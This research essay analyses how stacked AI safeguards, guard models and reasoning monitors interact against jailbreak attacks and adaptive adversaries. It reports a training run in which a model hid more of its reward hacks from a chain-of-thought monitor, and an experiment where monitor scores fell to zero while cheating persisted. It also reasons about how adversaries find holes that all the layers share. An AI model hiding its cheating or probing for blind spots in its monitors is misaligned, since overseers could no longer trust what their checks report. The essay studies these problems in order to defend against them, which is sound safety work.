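Requiring a request to succeed twice lowers the success rate by 7 points even when there are no safeguards to interact. The gap was also 7 points for a pair of text filters that had almost no effect on the attack. Whatever the cause, a company that wants to know how often attacks get past its combined safeguards has to test them all together.

### Credit depends on the adversary

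As mentioned earlier, the guard model let through 3% of requests in this attack and 19% in a much shorter one. The comparison with the undefended model makes the difference larger still:

| Safeguard | Success rate, long attack | Success rate, short attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Added instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard model cut the success rate by 71 points in the long attack and by only 3 in the short one. The added instructions had no effect in the long attack but cut the rate by 15 points in the short one. A company that ran only the short attack could reasonably have kept the instructions and dropped the guard model, losing the only one of the two that worked against the long attack. The 3-point figure may be too low, because attacks on a defended model got a longer search, starting from attempts that had already worked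 on the undefended one. But the extra search can't easily explain why the ranking of the two safeguards reversed.

All these numbers come from two small, old models, Vicuna-7B (the main target) and Llama 2 7B. Both were released in 2023, so the percentages can't be applied to the stacks around current models. Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately chose a weakly protected main target, since nobody can measure how misses coincide when there are hardly any. On Llama 2, all seven safeguards together had no leaks in 300 attempts, which left nothing to correlate. The method will be least informative for the stacks that matter most, because companies with good safeguards will also have too few misses to compare.

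### When one layer changes another

The same study has clearer evidence of interaction in its results on harmless requests. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives or which answer it returns, so the safeguards around them handled different inputs than in the separate tests. A company that relied on the separate tests would have underestimated how often its stack refused legitimate users.

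Training can change another safeguard even more. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent. But features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

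Consider an ideal monitor that reads the reasoning and catches every shortcut the model mentions. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the monitor's results for every 100 shortcuts at the start would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned, so the monitor catches them | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned, so the monitor misses them | 11 | 46 |

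The unchanged monitor misses four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start. Its alarms fall by about 10%, so a manager who saw only the alarms might credit the penalty with making the model more honest. A monitor that counted suspicious words would be even more misleading, because their number falls by 61%.

Some of the additional shortcuts might have appeared without the penalty. But if the model had still left only 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, the monitor would have missed 14 of the 126, not 46. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more of them unmentioned. This is only one small run, though, and other models or penalties could produce a larger or smaller effect.

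The example makes it hard to give the monitor a fixed amount of credit. A test at the start would give a miss rate of 11%, but that figure would be wrong by a factor of three in a safety case written after training. The penalty is also hard to credit, because it might reduce shortcuts in a stack without a reasoning monitor but do harm in a stack with one. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy protects the monitor, but Google then has to discourage shortcuts in some other way.

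Another experiment shows that a low monitor score after training can be weak evidence that a model has stopped cheating. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a small language model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. The monitors had first passed a test of telling cheating from honest work. In six runs, the researchers penalized the model when a monitor that examined its reasoning gave a high score. The typical monitor score at the end was zero in every run, but the share of answers that cheated ranged from 9% to 94%. That share varied almost as much between runs that differed only in random seed.

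The model had no information about the monitor's identity or scores, so it did not have to plan to deceive anyone. Zhou and Tao could tell the runs apart only because they also checked the finished programs with tests not used in training. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and settings under which cheating was already common, so we can't infer from their results how often this happens at large AI companies. But the results do show that a company needs some check outside training before it credits a monitor with better behaviour.

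### Does correlation matter against an intelligent adversary?

Some critics conclude that statistics about correlated misses are irrelevant when the adversary is intelligent. Their argument runs like this:

1. Miss rates and correlations are averages over a particular mix of attempts.
2. An intelligent adversary chooses its attempts after learning about the safeguards.
3. It will choose attempts that all the safeguards miss.
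4. The measured averages are therefore no guide to how often it will succeed.

The critics are right about the averages. Littlewood and Strigini, who defend the use of probability in security, write the joint miss rate of two safeguards as:

joint miss rate = Σ P(x) × θ₁(x) × θ₂(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next attempt is x, and θ₁(x) and θ₂(x) are the two safeguards' chances of missing it. The company can measure and improve the θ values, but the adversary controls P(x), as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge.

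Littlewood and Strigini argued that probability applies to deliberate attacks, in reply to security specialists who thought it could not. Attackers know what they intend to do, but they don't know everything about the system, and its owner doesn't know what they will try or when. People had once made the same objection about software, because a program with a bug fails every time the same conditions occur. Engineers still needed probabilities because nobody could predict when those conditions would next occur.

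Brown and Cox (2011) make a better version of the objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They accept that the defender is uncertain, but argue that an estimate can change what it is meant to predict. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. He chooses the third, so the attacks the experts considered most likely never happen. Brown and Cox (2011) add in a separate article that such an estimate can be less accurate than a random guess.

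In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) saw no fundamental difference between conditional probabilities for terrorism and those for natural hazards. Critics disputed this view, and a committee of the US National Research Council had already objected to using event trees for terrorism because terrorists adapt.

Secrecy does not solve the problem if the attacker can do research. In Brown and Cox's example, attack plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends defending only against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't:

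| Defence | Expected deaths from B | Expected deaths from A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only against B | 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 120,000 | 180,000 |
| Against both | 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 = 24,000 | 144,000 |

Defending against both plans is now better, although neither plan's initial chance of success has changed. To credit a safeguard with reducing risk, a company therefore has to decide what the adversary could find out before acting.

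The company can test this directly with an AI system. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* proposes tests of whether a model can work out facts about its setting and use them, and whether it can reason its way around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely cannot scheme successfully, so fixed miss rates would be a more reasonable guide to its behaviour. The company has to make this argument again for every new model, and the argument does not cover adaptation through training. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, for example, the model learned to satisfy a monitor it had no information about.

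An adversary can exploit a flaw shared by every layer only if the flaw exists and the adversary has the resources to find it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of several servers that each have a good password. An attacker who has to guess every password needs several times the effort of breaking into one server, while an attacker who finds a flaw common to all the servers needs hardly any more than that. Correlation between layers matters here because it affects how long the adversary has to search.

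In the invented stack, suppose the adversary picks actions at random until one leaks, and the company stops it after the tenth catch:

| Safeguards | Average attempts until the first leak | Chance of a leak before the tenth catch |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, if independent | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| A, B and C, with the observed overlap | 200 | 4.9% |
| A and C only | 100 | 9.6% |
| B and C only | 20 | 40% |

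The overlap between the monitors cuts the adversary's search to a fifth of its length. Monitor B makes the search twice as long and the filter makes it ten times as long, the same ratios as their risk achievement worths. The rule of stopping after ten catches is also a safeguard, and it deserves much of the credit because without it the adversary would eventually succeed against any of these stacks.

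A capable adversary would probably need fewer attempts than this, because it would learn from its failures. It might also practise on a copy of the stack, where no one counts how often it is caught. It also has to find a hole only once. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until somebody fixes it, so they suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion. For AI agents that share their discoveries, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, that means the time until any one of them succeeds.

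Adding safeguards doesn't always make it harder for an adversary to find an attack that works. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards, every pair let through at least as much as its better member did alone. A safeguard makes the search harder only if it blocks attempts that would otherwise have worked.

**Worst cases instead of averages.** A company can also stop relying on one mix of attempts and measure each type separately. Take the earlier version of the invented stack in which 10% of actions are hard to recognize. The filter misses 10% of both hard and easy actions, while each monitor misses 70% of the hard ones and about 3% of the easy ones. An adversary that learns this will attempt only hard actions:

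| Safeguards | Leak rate, usual mix | Leak rate, hard actions only | Limit for any mix of hard and easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.5% | 4.9% | 10% |
| A and C only | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| B and C only | 5% | 49% | 70% |

The middle two columns are calculated assuming that the safeguards miss independently within each type of attack. The last column doesn't need that assumption because it uses a bound from Littlewood and Strigini, which is that the safeguards together can't miss more of any type of attack than the best of them misses alone. The best safeguard misses 10% of hard actions and about 3% of easy ones when the filter is present, so no more than 10% of actions can get through, whatever the mix of hard and easy ones.

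Averages over the usual mix of attempts understate the filter's importance. In that mix, removing the filter adds nine times as many leaks as removing monitor B. When the adversary attempts only hard actions, removing the filter adds 21 times as many. Removing the filter also raises the limit by 60 points, while removing B doesn't change it. So the critics' argument is a good reason to reject a single correlation averaged over all attempts, but not to ignore shared weaknesses. The filter is valuable because it does not share the monitors' weakness on hard actions, and it becomes more valuable when an adversary looks for that weakness.

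The 10% limit assumes that the list of types is complete and that the adversary can't pick out the worst cases within a type. If the filter catches 90% of hard actions but always misses the other 10%, an adversary that can recognize those will get past it every time. Dividing hard actions into narrower types would expose the problem but leave fewer test cases in each. A new red-team search against the full stack can show that the worst case is at least as bad as what the team found.

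Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, in which the defender lists the adversaries consistent with what it knows and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. For the two attacks in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, this method would favour the guard model, whose worst result was 19%, over the added instructions, whose worst was 75%. A third attack might reverse that choice, because the method covers only the listed adversaries.

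The list also has to leave out adversaries that know everything. If an adversary already knows the 5 actions that get past all three safeguards in the invented stack, it succeeds 100% of the time even if any one safeguard is removed. Each safeguard therefore has a marginal contribution of zero, although together they stop 995 of the 1,000 actions that an adversary without this knowledge might try. A useful estimate of what a safeguard prevents has to specify what the adversary knows, how many attempts it can make, and whether it can practise unobserved.
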